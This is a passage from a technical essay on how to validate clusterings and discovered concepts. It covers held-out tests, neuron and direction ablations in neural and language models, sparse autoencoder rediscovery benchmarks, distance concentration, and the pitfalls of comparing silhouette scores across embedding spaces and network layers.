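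The argument that purpose defines quality leads to the same place, but a prediction task also supplies a number, and that number can be used to choose $k$. The chosen $k$ need not reflect any groups in the data, however. Suppose $n$ points evenly fill the line from 0 to 1, and some outcome rises steadily from 0 to 1 along it, with random noise of standard deviation 0.5. We divide the line into $k$ equal pieces and predict the outcome of a new point by the average of its piece. The expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is roughly

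$$\frac{1}{12k^2} + \frac{0.25\,k}{n}.$$

The first term comes from differences within a piece, and the second from averaging over only $n/k$ points. With 100 points the error is lowest for 4 pieces, and with 10,000 points it is lowest for 19. Each is the right number of pieces for this task with that many points, although the line contains no groups.

### New data and new kinds of data

A more modest requirement is that a clustering should hold up on data not used to produce it. Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix set out a framework for this in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data* (2022). The researcher can set aside part of the dataset before the analysis or use a separate dataset. They can then cluster the new data afresh and compare the results, or assign the new items to the old groups and check whether the groups keep their properties.

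*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) applies Lange and colleagues' prediction test to two datasets, using 70 per cent of each to find clusters and the rest to check them. In the Author dataset, the clusters predicted for the held-out data and those found by clustering it afresh largely agreed on four groups. In PANCAN, a cancer dataset, the agreement was lower and the procedure confused two of the clusters.

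Testing a clustering on data that was set aside protects against groups that arose by chance in one sample, and against results that look good only because a researcher tried hundreds of settings and kept the best. It does not protect against arbitrary boundaries. If k-means splits points spread evenly along a line into two halves, it will make the same split in new data. A different kind of information, such as how patients responded to a drug, can sometimes show that the boundary is arbitrary.

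Even then, the evidence for a boundary is how much better it predicts the outcome than other boundaries do. If the outcome rises steadily and without noise along the evenly filled line, cutting the line at 0.5 accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in the outcome, and cutting it at 0.4 accounts for 72 per cent. If the outcome instead jumps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, the figures are 100 and 67 per cent. Only the second case gives much reason to prefer one boundary to the other. An outcome can therefore justify a boundary even where the measurements show no gap, which no measure of compactness or separation could do.

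### Removing groups of neurons

With a neural network, researchers can intervene as well as predict. An early attempt, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), clustered the neurons of small image classifiers by the strength of their connections. It scored the result with the normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the connections between cluster $X_i$ and the rest of the network, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all connections its neurons have. Each term is the share of the cluster's connection strength that leads out of it, so the n-cut is an internal index for networks, and a lower value is better.

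The paper also used a null model, made by shuffling the weights within each layer. Ten networks were trained on pictures of clothing with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Their average n-cut with four clusters was 1.73, against 2.01 after shuffling. This means that on average about 43 per cent of a cluster's connection strength led out of it, compared with 50 per cent in the shuffled networks. All ten networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their 320 shuffles, but the difference is not large, and the paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic".

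To test whether the clusters affected accuracy, the researchers disabled one at a time within a single layer and measured the loss. They counted a cluster as important only if it held at least 5 per cent of the layer's neurons, removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and this loss was larger than that from removing any of 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer. In a network with ten clusters, some met all three criteria. Many others were too small, or removing them lowered accuracy more than removing the random sets did, but not by enough to matter in practice.

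Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the test to larger networks, with 19 random sets for every cluster. They summarised the results in two ways. The first depends on how each cluster ranks among its random sets. It is about 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random sets, and higher if unusually many of them rank near the top. The second compares the average damage, with 1 meaning that clusters and random sets do equal damage. These are the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network:

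| Network | Images | Clusters near the top (chance: 0.98) | Average damage (equal: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional | Digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

In three of the five networks, an unusual number of clusters rank near the top, yet the average cluster does less damage than a random set. This could happen if the clustering gathers the most important neurons into a few groups. The other groups would then matter very little, while a random set would usually contain a few important neurons. A researcher who reported only one of the two numbers could make the clusters look much better or much worse than random.

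Hod and colleagues also looked for signs of what the clusters do. If one cluster recognised animals, removing it should harm some classes of image more than others. That rarely happened, and removing a cluster often spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing a random set of neurons did. But a single artificial image could usually excite the neurons of a cluster more strongly than those of a random set, so the neurons in a cluster seem to respond to something in common. Hod and colleagues recommend their method for finding groups that deserve closer study, not for identifying what a group does.

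### Removing a concept's direction

In language models, researchers more often remove a direction than a set of neurons. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, train a small encoder together with a codebook of 400 vectors, and assign each token's encoded activation to the nearest vector. As in k-means, every token then belongs to exactly one group. The average of a group's encoded activations is its concept vector $v$. To test a concept, they take the activation $h$ from which the model makes its prediction and remove the part that lies along $v$:

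$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

They count a large change in the model's confidence as a sign that the concept mattered. For Llama 2 on toxic comments, the change was 0.123 with the codebook, 0.050 with k-means and 0.080 with hierarchical clustering. For RoBERTa, an older model, on news topics, the changes were nearly equal, at 0.726, 0.718 and 0.722 respectively. The codebook had the largest effect in six of the nine settings in the main comparison.

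That comparison can rank clustering methods, but it doesn't show how much damage removing an unrelated direction would do. The ranking also depends on how much one removes. For a Qwen model on toxic comments, switching off the most active SAE feature changed the confidence by 0.10, and switching off the five most active changed it by 0.33, slightly more than the 0.30 for a codebook concept.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, included such controls for a related method. In each text they found the word that contributed most to the model's prediction and removed that word's concept vector from the representation of the whole text. A separate classifier, trained on intact representations, then predicted the label. For comparison, they instead removed a random direction or other concepts from the same codebook. The table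 gives the classifier's accuracy in five of the nine settings with both controls.

| Model and task | Intact | Random direction | Other concepts | Assigned concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Qwen, news topics | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

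Removing a random direction is a weak control. RoBERTa's activations have 768 dimensions, so it takes away, on average, only 1/768 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.13 per cent. Removing almost any direction learned from the activations would do more damage. Removing other concepts is a much better control, and it did considerable harm. For RoBERTa on news topics, it produced most of the loss caused by removing the assigned concept. Removing the assigned concept still did more damage in eight of the nine settings, but Garg and colleagues preferred control concepts far from the assigned one, which probably weakened this control.

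The accuracy of 0.06 on film reviews is suspicious. The reviews are either positive or negative, so a classifier that had lost all information about sentiment would be right about half the time. This one was wrong about nearly every review, so the altered representation still contained the sentiment, with its sign reversed.

The formula for removing a direction can produce such a reversal. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is about 10 for every text, and the second is positive for favourable reviews and negative for unfavourable ones. A mildly favourable review lies at $(10, 1)$, and the concept vector of its most important word is $(10, 5)$. Removing that direction leaves $(1.6, -3.2)$, which looks unfavourable. The two vectors are similar mainly because all texts share the first coordinate, and this similarity makes the formula subtract 4.2 from a second coordinate that was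 only 1. If one first subtracts the average activation, $(10, 0)$, from both vectors, the same operation leaves $(0, 0)$, which removes the sentiment without reversing it.

SAEs did badly on some models in this test. For Llama 2 on film reviews, removing ten SAE directions lowered accuracy by 0.3 per cent, while removing a cluster's centroid lowered it by 14 per cent. Garg and colleagues suggest that this is because SAEs split a concept among many features. The gap might also arise partly because a centroid always contains whatever the activations have in common, which an SAE direction need not contain.

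The classifier also shows only what someone can read from the representation, not what the language model does with it. Yu and colleagues' test is better in this respect because it measures the model's own output. A convincing test would combine this measurement with a control that removes other learned concepts. Without such a control, an effect on the output is weak evidence for a particular direction. The good editing scores of some partly frozen SAEs also suggest this.

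### Hiding known categories

In another test, borrowed from benchmarks of clustering indices, researchers hide categories they already know, run the discovery method, and see whether it finds them. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs without labels on the activations of DINOv3, an image model. They then tested them on a different image collection, ADE20K, in which people had marked the objects in each scene.

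They report several scores, including purity and coverage. Purity is the share of a feature's 16 most active image patches that belong to one class. Coverage is the share of classes for which at least one feature reaches an average precision of 0.3. An average precision of 1 would mean that the feature is more active on every patch of the class than on any other patch. All the methods in the table used 16,384 clusters or features, except principal component analysis (PCA) and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF), a related decomposition.

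| Method | Explained variance | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| PCA | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| SemiNMF | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Explained variance is a poor guide to coverage. The plain Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the activations worse than k-means or the ReLU SAE, but its features match far more of the hidden classes.

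The k-means clusters had high purity but almost no coverage, which can happen when a category is split across many clusters. Suppose k-means divides 10,000 patches of chairs into 50 clusters of 200 patches each, with nothing else in them. Each cluster is perfectly pure but contains only 2 per cent of the chairs. Such splitting is likely with 16,384 clusters, and a smaller $k$ might have given better coverage. The SAEs have as many features, but these can overlap, so one feature can cover all chairs while others mark particular kinds. The test therefore shows an advantage of overlapping categories, but it doesn't show that k-means grouped the patches wrongly.

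Beattie and colleagues next tried images of fish with ten labelled body parts. Seven parts had a feature that passed the same threshold, and common parts did better than rare ones. The categories people have already labelled are often common and conspicuous, so a method that rediscovers them may still miss the rare ones that researchers studying an AI system might be looking for.

The last experiment came closest to real discovery. Some species of *Heliconius* butterfly look almost identical, and biologists have spent decades finding small differences between them. Beattie and colleagues ranked SAE features by how well they separated two such species, using only the species labels. For each of three pairs, a specialist among the researchers examined the top five features. In each pair, three to five of these corresponded to known distinguishing traits, always including the top-ranked one.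 One image that ranked high for the wrong species turned out to be mislabelled, an error that nobody had planted in the test.

The features that matched no known trait may be useless, or they may be differences that biologists have missed. A rediscovery test counts both as failures, although the method is meant to find the second kind. Beattie and colleagues therefore present their results as a check on the method and leave the discovery of unknown traits to future work.

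### Changing one thing in the picture

A feature can match a hidden label for the wrong reason. If all the birds of one species in a collection have spotted breasts, a feature that recognises the species will match the label "spotted breast" quite well. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) combined rediscovery with an intervention to catch such cases.

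Klotz and colleagues first match each labelled attribute to as many as three SAE features, since one concept may be spread across several features. They pick the best-matching feature, set aside the images it accounts for, and look for another feature that fits the remaining images. They stop when another feature brings no improvement. To allow for chance matches, they subtract the score of an untrained SAE.

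They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example the same bird first with a plain breast and then with a spotted one. Between the first picture and the second, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. The score is $\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$, where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change for the added attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average change for the removed one. This score was close to zero for an untrained SAE, while a popular score for whether each feature has a single meaning hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

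For TopK SAEs on bird pictures, the match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, where the edit removed a whole object, the two scores were almost uncorrelated across SAEs when several features could share a label. A good match with known labels therefore does not guarantee that a feature responds to the thing the label names.

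This intervention changes the input, whereas the lesion tests change the network. A feature could respond perfectly to spots but have no effect on the rest of the network, and a direction could strongly affect the output without standing for anything a person would recognise. Evidence that a network uses a category must therefore show both that a feature responds to the category in the input and that the output depends on that feature.

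### Concepts that others can learn

Labels are no help if a network has learned something that people don't know. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) addresses this problem in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues looked for directions in its activations that distinguished between the lines of play it selected and inferior ones it had considered. Each direction was a candidate concept, and the positions that activated it most strongly served as examples.

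Schut and colleagues filtered the candidate concepts by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each one and checking whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in other positions with the same concept. If the examples had nothing in common, learning from some of them should not help much with the rest. They also looked for concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

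Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. The test was demanding because the concepts had to be useful to experts who had no names for them. But four players are too few to tell whether they learned these concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style.

People can also find a category useful for reasons unrelated to how the network works. Garg and colleagues showed 14 people word clouds of the concepts behind 19 film reviews and asked them to guess the model's verdict without seeing the reviews. The guesses were right 78 per cent of the time with their method and 54 per cent with hierarchical clustering. A cloud containing only the word "positive" or "negative", copied from the model's output, would have scored 100 per cent without explaining how the model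 reached its verdict. The grandmasters' progress likewise shows that people can learn from the positions a direction picks out. Showing that AlphaZero relies on that direction would require removing it and checking whether the program stops finding those moves but still plays well otherwise.

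## Does the choice of space decide the score?

Internal indices are calculated from distances, so someone has to choose how to measure distance before there is anything to score. By contrast, whether AlphaZero still finds a move after a direction is removed doesn't depend on how anyone measures the distance between two positions.

Biologists often replace each count $x$ of gene transcripts with $\log(1+x)$. Doing the same to the earlier points 0, 1, 4, 5, 20 and 21 gives 0, 0.69, 1.61, 1.79, 3.04 and 3.09. The silhouette was higher for two groups than for three on the raw values (0.87 against 0.81), but it is higher for three on the logarithms (0.76 against 0.62).

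The raw gap between 5 and 20 is five times as wide as the gap between 1 and 4. After the transformation, the gaps are 1.25 and 0.92. The point that was at 5 is then almost as close to the right-hand pair as to the rest of its own group of four, and its silhouette drops from 0.78 to 0.20.

The right way to measure distance depends on what the numbers represent. For houses along a road, kilometres matter and taking logarithms would make no sense. For gene counts, ratios may matter more than differences, and then going from 1 to 4 is nearly as big a change as going from 5 to 20. The silhouette can't be used to choose between these measures. Squaring the raw values raises the score for two groups to 0.94, but that doesn't justify squaring the kilometres.

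### When all distances become alike

Two points drawn at random from a round cloud in $p$ dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, are about $\sqrt{2p}$ apart, because each coordinate adds 2 on average to their squared distance. This distance varies by about 1 however large $p$ is. In two dimensions, distances average 1.8 and vary by about 0.9, so some neighbours are much closer than others. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, they would average about 68 and still vary by only about 1, an effect called distance concentration.

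Now vary the number of dimensions for the two clouds with centres 6 apart that scored 0.08 in 100 dimensions. Points in different clouds are about $\sqrt{2p+36}$ apart, and the silhouette is roughly

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2p}{2p+36}}.$$

| Dimensions | Silhouette |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 2,304 | 0.004 |

The clouds are equally distinct in every row. Someone who knew the line joining the centres could sort the points by their position along it and misplace only about one in 740.

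Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, give a more general argument. Both $a$ and $b$ in the silhouette are averages of distances, so $a/b$ must lie between $d_{\min}/d_{\max}$ and $d_{\max}/d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest distances. If all distances approach the same value, $a/b$ goes to 1 and the silhouette goes to 0. Their proof requires either that the number of points stay fixed or that the number of dimensions grow faster than its fourth power. For 1,000 points that suggests about a trillion dimensions, so the theorem hardly ever applies. But the table shows that the silhouette can become tiny with far fewer dimensions.

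High dimension lowers the silhouette only if most of the dimensions contain only noise. If the two centres differed by 0.6 in every coordinate, the silhouette would stay near 0.08 for any $p$. Wang and Ye simulated 1,000 points in 20 groups with 50,000 coordinates. Scores computed on those coordinates tracked partition quality much better when about 10,000 coordinates differed between groups than when only 50 did, even though most of the extra differences were weak.

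Comparing a score with that of a single cloud cut in half still helps in 2,304 dimensions, where the halves score about 0.0003 and the two real clouds score about 14 times as much. The number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't excuse a low score. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026) reports low silhouettes for phrases embedded with several methods, including a LLaMA language model, and attributes them partly to distance concentration. The paper correctly concludes that the low scores don't invalidate the clustering, but phrases with no group structure would also score low. The paper's other criterion, how many accusatory phrases land in one cluster, is better evidence because it relates directly to the purpose of the clustering.

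### A few coordinates that outweigh the rest

Distances can also go wrong in the opposite way, when a few coordinates dominate them. In language models, a few coordinates often have values many times larger than the rest. Suppose that 3 of 2,304 coordinates have a standard deviation of 50 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The three contribute $3 \times 2{,}500 = 7{,}500$ to the total variance, and the other 2,301 contribute 2,301. The three therefore account for about 77 per cent of the average squared distance between two activations, and k-means will mostly divide the tokens by them.

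Explained variance has the same weakness. A sparse autoencoder that reconstructed only the three large coordinates and returned the average value for each of the others would score 0.77.

The usual remedy is to standardise, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This can change an index drastically. Suppose one coordinate is about 50 for punctuation marks and about −50 for words, with equal numbers of each, while the other 2,303 coordinates are noise with a standard deviation of 1. The silhouette of the division into punctuation and words is 0.44. After standardising, the silhouette of the same division of the same tokens is 0.0004.

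When a coordinate is large but nearly the same for every point, it cancels out of the straight-line distance between points but inflates their cosine similarity. This happened with the Pythia centroids before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation.

Giving large differences more weight sometimes works better. In *Canonical Correlation Patterns for Validating Clustering of Multivariate Time Series*, Degen, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) clustered stretches of time by how strongly several measurements were correlated. On their artificial data, the distance that worked best for the silhouette and Davies-Bouldin indices was the L5 norm, which raises each difference to the fifth power before adding them up. If two items differ by 0.8 in one coordinate and by 0.2 in nine others, the large difference makes up 31 per cent of the sum of plain differences, 64 per cent of the sum of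 squares and 99 per cent of the sum of fifth powers. But for matching clusters to reference patterns, another step in the same analysis, Degen and colleagues recommend the sum of plain differences.

A claim about a network's own categories needs a distance that reflects what the later layers respond to. A coordinate's raw size is a poor guide to its influence on those layers. Many language models rescale each activation before the next layer uses it and multiply every coordinate by its own learned factor, so a large coordinate may have little influence and a small one a lot. Standardising removes the differences in raw size but doesn't weight the coordinates by their influence.

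### Choosing a space by its score

Researchers often try several spaces and keep the one with the best index. *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models* (2025), for example, ranks nine text-embedding models by the silhouette of their clusters of climate news, from 0.57 down to 0.50. The paper first compressed each model's embeddings to ten dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. Each score therefore comes from a different space, and the 0.07 difference between the best and worst models may show only that UMAP packed one model's embeddings more tightly than the other's.

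Yerbury, Campello and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches*, found more than thirty studies that had used indices this way, including one that compared 6,992 combinations of settings. The indices' inventors had proposed them for choosing the number of groups or, in some cases, the algorithm. None of the papers on new indices that Yerbury and colleagues surveyed recommended using one to choose a normalisation, a representation or a distance measure.

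Anyone who tries it must first decide in which space to compute the index. Under a *fixed* scheme, one space serves for all the candidates. Under a *matching* scheme, the index for each partition uses the space that produced it. Under a *mean* scheme, every partition gets its average score over all the spaces. The six points show how much this matters. Let the candidates be the two groups that score best on the raw values and the three that score best on the logarithms:

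| Scheme | Two groups, from raw values | Three groups, from logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, raw values | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Fixed, logarithms | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Matching | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Scoring both partitions in one fixed space gives the higher score to the partition made in that space. Scoring each partition in its own space avoids that bias, but it compares numbers from two different scales. Yerbury and colleagues liken this to ranking a sprinter against a shot-putter by their results in their own events. They scored three million random partitions of one dataset in three spaces, and the distribution of silhouette scores had a different average, spread and shape in each. A score that is exceptional in one space may therefore be ordinary in another.

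The schemes were tested on over 2.7 million partitions of three collections of labelled data: 972 simulated datasets with compact, well-separated groups, 57 datasets with more varied shapes, and 112 sets of time series. Nine algorithms and six or seven distance measures were used to produce the partitions. Seven indices scored them, and the adjusted Rand index served as the standard. Each test varied either $k$ or the distance measure and held the other constant.

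The table gives the typical (median) correlation between the silhouette and the adjusted Rand index.

| Data | Choosing $k$, matching | Choosing a distance, matching | Choosing a distance, fixed Euclidean | Choosing a distance, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, compact groups | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Varied shapes | 0.64 | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Time series | −0.14 | 0.21 | −0.14 | 0.21 |

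An index that works well for choosing $k$ can work poorly for choosing a distance. On the simulated data, Calinski-Harabasz had the highest correlation of all seven indices for choosing $k$, at 0.85 with matching distances, but its correlation for choosing a distance was 0.08.

Yerbury and colleagues also counted how often an index and the adjusted Rand index picked the same best partition. On the simulated data, the two typically agreed no more than half as often when choosing a distance as when choosing $k$. This understates the difference, because there were only 6 distances to choose from but 49 values of $k$, so guessing would have succeeded far more often with the distances.

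On the other two collections, success rates for choosing a distance rarely exceeded 30 per cent, and those for choosing $k$ were far lower than on the simulated data. For time series, most indices did slightly better at choosing a distance than at choosing $k$. Some of that advantage may come from having fewer candidates, with 7 distances against 11 values of $k$. The low success rates are partly due to the labels, because only 41 of the 112 time-series datasets had any partition with an adjusted Rand index above 0.6. The fixed scheme worked much better on time series with a distance designed for them (a correlation of 0.54) than with the Euclidean one, but someone who already knows which distance suits the data doesn't need an index to choose it.

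Yerbury and colleagues conclude that indices are unsuitable for choosing a space, and the simulated data strongly support this. On harder data, the indices are so unreliable at both tasks that we can learn little from comparing them. The experiments varied only the distance measure, so extending the conclusion to normalisations and learned representations relies on the argument about incomparable scales, which does seem to apply equally to them.

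They recommend using an index only to rank partitions made in the same space, and computing it in that space. To choose the space, a researcher should consider what kind of similarity matters in the field, look at plots where possible, and test candidate spaces on well-labelled data of the same kind or on a concrete outcome, such as forecast accuracy. Studies that still choose a space by its score should at least report which scheme they used.

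### Even a perfect index is not enough

The problem is harder to avoid in deep clustering, where a neural network learns the embedding space and the groups together, so every training run produces its own space. Researchers usually score each partition in the space learned with it. This is the matching scheme, and Wang and Ye call the result a paired score.

Wang and Ye prove that such comparisons can fail even if the index is perfect within each space. Let $\rho_1$ be the better of two partitions, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ the spaces they came with, and $\pi(\rho \mid Z)$ the score of partition $\rho$ in space $Z$. The difference between the paired scores has two parts:

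$$\pi(\rho_1 \mid Z_1) - \pi(\rho_2 \mid Z_2) = \underbrace{\pi(\rho_1 \mid Z_1) - \pi(\rho_2 \mid Z_1)}_{\text{change of partition}} + \underbrace{\pi(\rho_2 \mid Z_1) - \pi(\rho_2 \mid Z_2)}_{\text{change of space}}.$$

When two partitions are scored in different spaces, the difference between their scores has two parts, one from the change of partition and one from the change of space. A perfect index, one that always ranks partitions correctly within a space, makes the first part positive when the better partition is compared with the worse, but it doesn't limit the second. Suppose the better partition scores 0.5 in the first space and 0.8 in the second, while the worse one scores 0.4 and 0.7. The index ranks them correctly in both spaces. But if the better partition is scored only in the first space and the worse only in the second, the better one loses, 0.5 to 0.7. The change of partition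 contributes 0.1 to the difference and the change of space contributes −0.3.

The theorem assumes that the spaces are "distinguishable". This means, roughly, that moving a partition to the other space can raise its score by more than any change of partition within the original space could, and that the chance of this doesn't vanish as the data grow. The conclusion follows from this assumption in a line of algebra, so the theorem is best read as a precise statement of what can go wrong. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

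Wang and Ye's remedy, adaptive clustering evaluation (ACE), scores every partition in every space:

1. A statistical test checks each space for more than one peak in the density of points, and the procedure drops the spaces that fail. If all fail, it keeps them all.
2. In each remaining space, the index scores all the partitions, including those that came from other spaces. The procedure then groups together spaces that rank the partitions similarly.
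3. Within each group of spaces, a partition's final score is a weighted average, with more weight on spaces that agree with many others. The procedure uses the group with the highest average score.

Wang and Ye tested this on up to eight image collections with two deep clustering methods, JULE and DEPICT, each trained with many settings. The table shows how well each kind of score ranked the resulting partitions, measured by its average rank correlation with normalised mutual information, an external index. Raw scores use the original pixels, and pooled scores are plain averages over the spaces.

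| Method and index | Raw | Paired | Pooled | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JULE, silhouette | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| JULE, Calinski-Harabasz | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| JULE, Davies-Bouldin | −0.66 | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| DEPICT, silhouette | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DEPICT, Calinski-Harabasz | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| DEPICT, Davies-Bouldin | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Paired scores do worse than ACE in every row, sometimes by a wide margin. In a separate test of choosing $k$, several indices with ACE gave 40 or 50 groups for a collection of 41 people's faces, while the paired score gave 5.

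For the silhouette and Calinski-Harabasz, though, most of the improvement in the table comes from averaging over the spaces. The silhouettes in the table use Euclidean distance. When $k$ had to be chosen with that version, ACE was no better than the plain average (0.74 for both with JULE, and 0.65 against 0.67 with DEPICT). With cosine distance, the two were again nearly equal for JULE (0.71 against 0.70), but ACE was much better for DEPICT (0.86 against 0.59). Averaging also worked well for the silhouette in Yerbury and colleagues' experiments, where the mean scheme beat the matching one on two collections and tied with it on the third. But averaging fixed Calinski-Harabasz in Wang and Ye's experiments and not in theirs, so it doesn't reliably work for every index.

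ACE also relies on agreement between spaces, which can mislead. If two spaces each order a pair of partitions correctly with probability 0.9, independently of one another, they agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If each is right with probability 0.1, they agree just as often. Wang and Ye know this and use the average score to tell good groups of spaces from bad ones, reasoning that bad spaces usually give lower scores. This last step again compares scores from different spaces. The experiments suggest that it often works, but Wang and Ye's theorem does not guarantee that it will.

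### The same cells in different embeddings

Single-cell biology provides an independent case in which the groups are known labels instead of clusters. When laboratories pool their data, cells of the same type can look different just because different people processed them. Integration methods produce an embedding meant to remove these "batch effects" while keeping the cell types apart. To compare the methods, biologists compute silhouettes in each method's embedding, once with the cell types as groups (higher is better) and once with the batches as groups. Batches should overlap, so the batch score is $1 - |s|$, which is 1 when the silhouette $s$ is 0.

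Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, show that both scores can rank embeddings wrongly. The cell-type score goes up when an embedding packs cells of one type more tightly, even if it represents their biology no better. The batch score can also miss large differences between batches. Suppose there are four samples from two sites, and the two samples from each site overlap completely but the sites lie far apart. For any cell, the nearest other batch is the other sample from the same site, so $a$ and $b$ are equal and $s$ is 0. The batch score is therefore perfect even though the sites are still separated.

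Something similar happened with real bone marrow cells from two sites, where worse embeddings got better batch scores. On a breast atlas of about 51,000 cells, the batch score reversed the correct order. On a lung atlas of about 585,000 cells, it got the order right, but good and bad integrations scored nearly the same. The cell-type score was right for the breast atlas but barely distinguished a poor integration from a good one for the lung atlas. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found the batch score in 66 publications in the Nature group of journals alone.

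Part of the failure comes from the formula and would occur even in a single space. When they averaged over all other batches instead of using only the nearest one, and used cosine instead of Euclidean distance, the rankings were correct on all their real and simulated sequencing data. For cell types, they recommend clustering each embedding and comparing the clusters with the labels by an external index. Agreement with labels is not measured in units of distance, so it is safer to compare between embeddings.

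Checking against labels does not prevent a misleading score if the embedding was trained on those labels. Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025), in *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, trained a small network called Islander to sort cells by their labelled type. It beat every established method on a standard set of 12 measures, across 11 cell atlases, by turning each type into an isolated island. In the developing lung, where several kinds of fibroblast shade into one another, Islander separated them completely. The positions of the islands were largely arbitrary. Over three training runs, as many as 14 different cell types appeared among the five nearest neighbours of one kind of fibroblast.

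When Wang and colleagues scored the same embeddings with broader cell types, Islander fell to 0.523, below plain principal component analysis at 0.557. Islander is an example of an embedding that can score well without being good, just as the lopsided partitions of Gagolewski and colleagues were examples of such clusterings. Anyone free to choose the space can give any partition a silhouette near 1 by moving each group to its own point.

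### Silhouettes from layer to layer

Each layer of a network represents the same inputs in a different space, and researchers often plot an index against the layer to find where a category is clearest. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LASA* to make language models safer in languages with little training data. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in Swahili. *LASA* looks for a layer where a request's meaning matters more than its language, so that safety training at that layer would carry over to other languages.

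They translated a set of requests into several languages and recorded the activations in each layer $l$. They then computed two silhouettes, $S_l^{\text{meaning}}$ with all translations of one request as a group, and $S_l^{\text{language}}$ with all requests in one language as a group. The "semantic bottleneck" is the layer where

$$S_l^{\text{meaning}} - S_l^{\text{language}}$$

is largest. In Llama-3.1-8B it is layer 14 of 32, and in six Qwen models it lies between 45 and 68 per cent of the way through. The silhouette for meaning rises towards the middle layers and falls again, while the one for language does the reverse.

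This procedure involves two different comparisons. Within one layer, it compares two partitions of the same points with the same distances. Between layers, it compares scores from different spaces. A simple model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that the squared distance between two activations is the sum of a part $M$ if their meanings differ, a part $L$ if their languages differ, and a part $N$ for everything peculiar to the individual sentence. With many requests and languages, the two silhouettes are roughly

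$$S^{\text{meaning}} \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{L+N}{M+L+N}}, \qquad S^{\text{language}} \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{M+N}{M+L+N}}.$$

The silhouette for meaning is the higher one exactly when $M$ is greater than $L$, whatever the value of $N$. So the sign of the difference answers a clear question about a single layer. The size of the difference depends on $N$ as well. Here are two imaginary layers:

| Layer | $M$ | $L$ | $N$ | Meaning | Language | Difference |
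|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Meaning outweighs language by four to one in layer A and by eight to one in layer B. The rule would still select A, because B's activations vary more in other ways. Subtracting one silhouette from the other doesn't remove this effect, because the extra variation shrinks both.

(Even within a layer, zero is not an entirely fair dividing line. There are normally many more requests than languages, and when a partition has many small groups, the nearest other group is more likely to be close by chance. That lowers the silhouette for meaning. Shuffling the labels and recomputing both scores would show by how much.)

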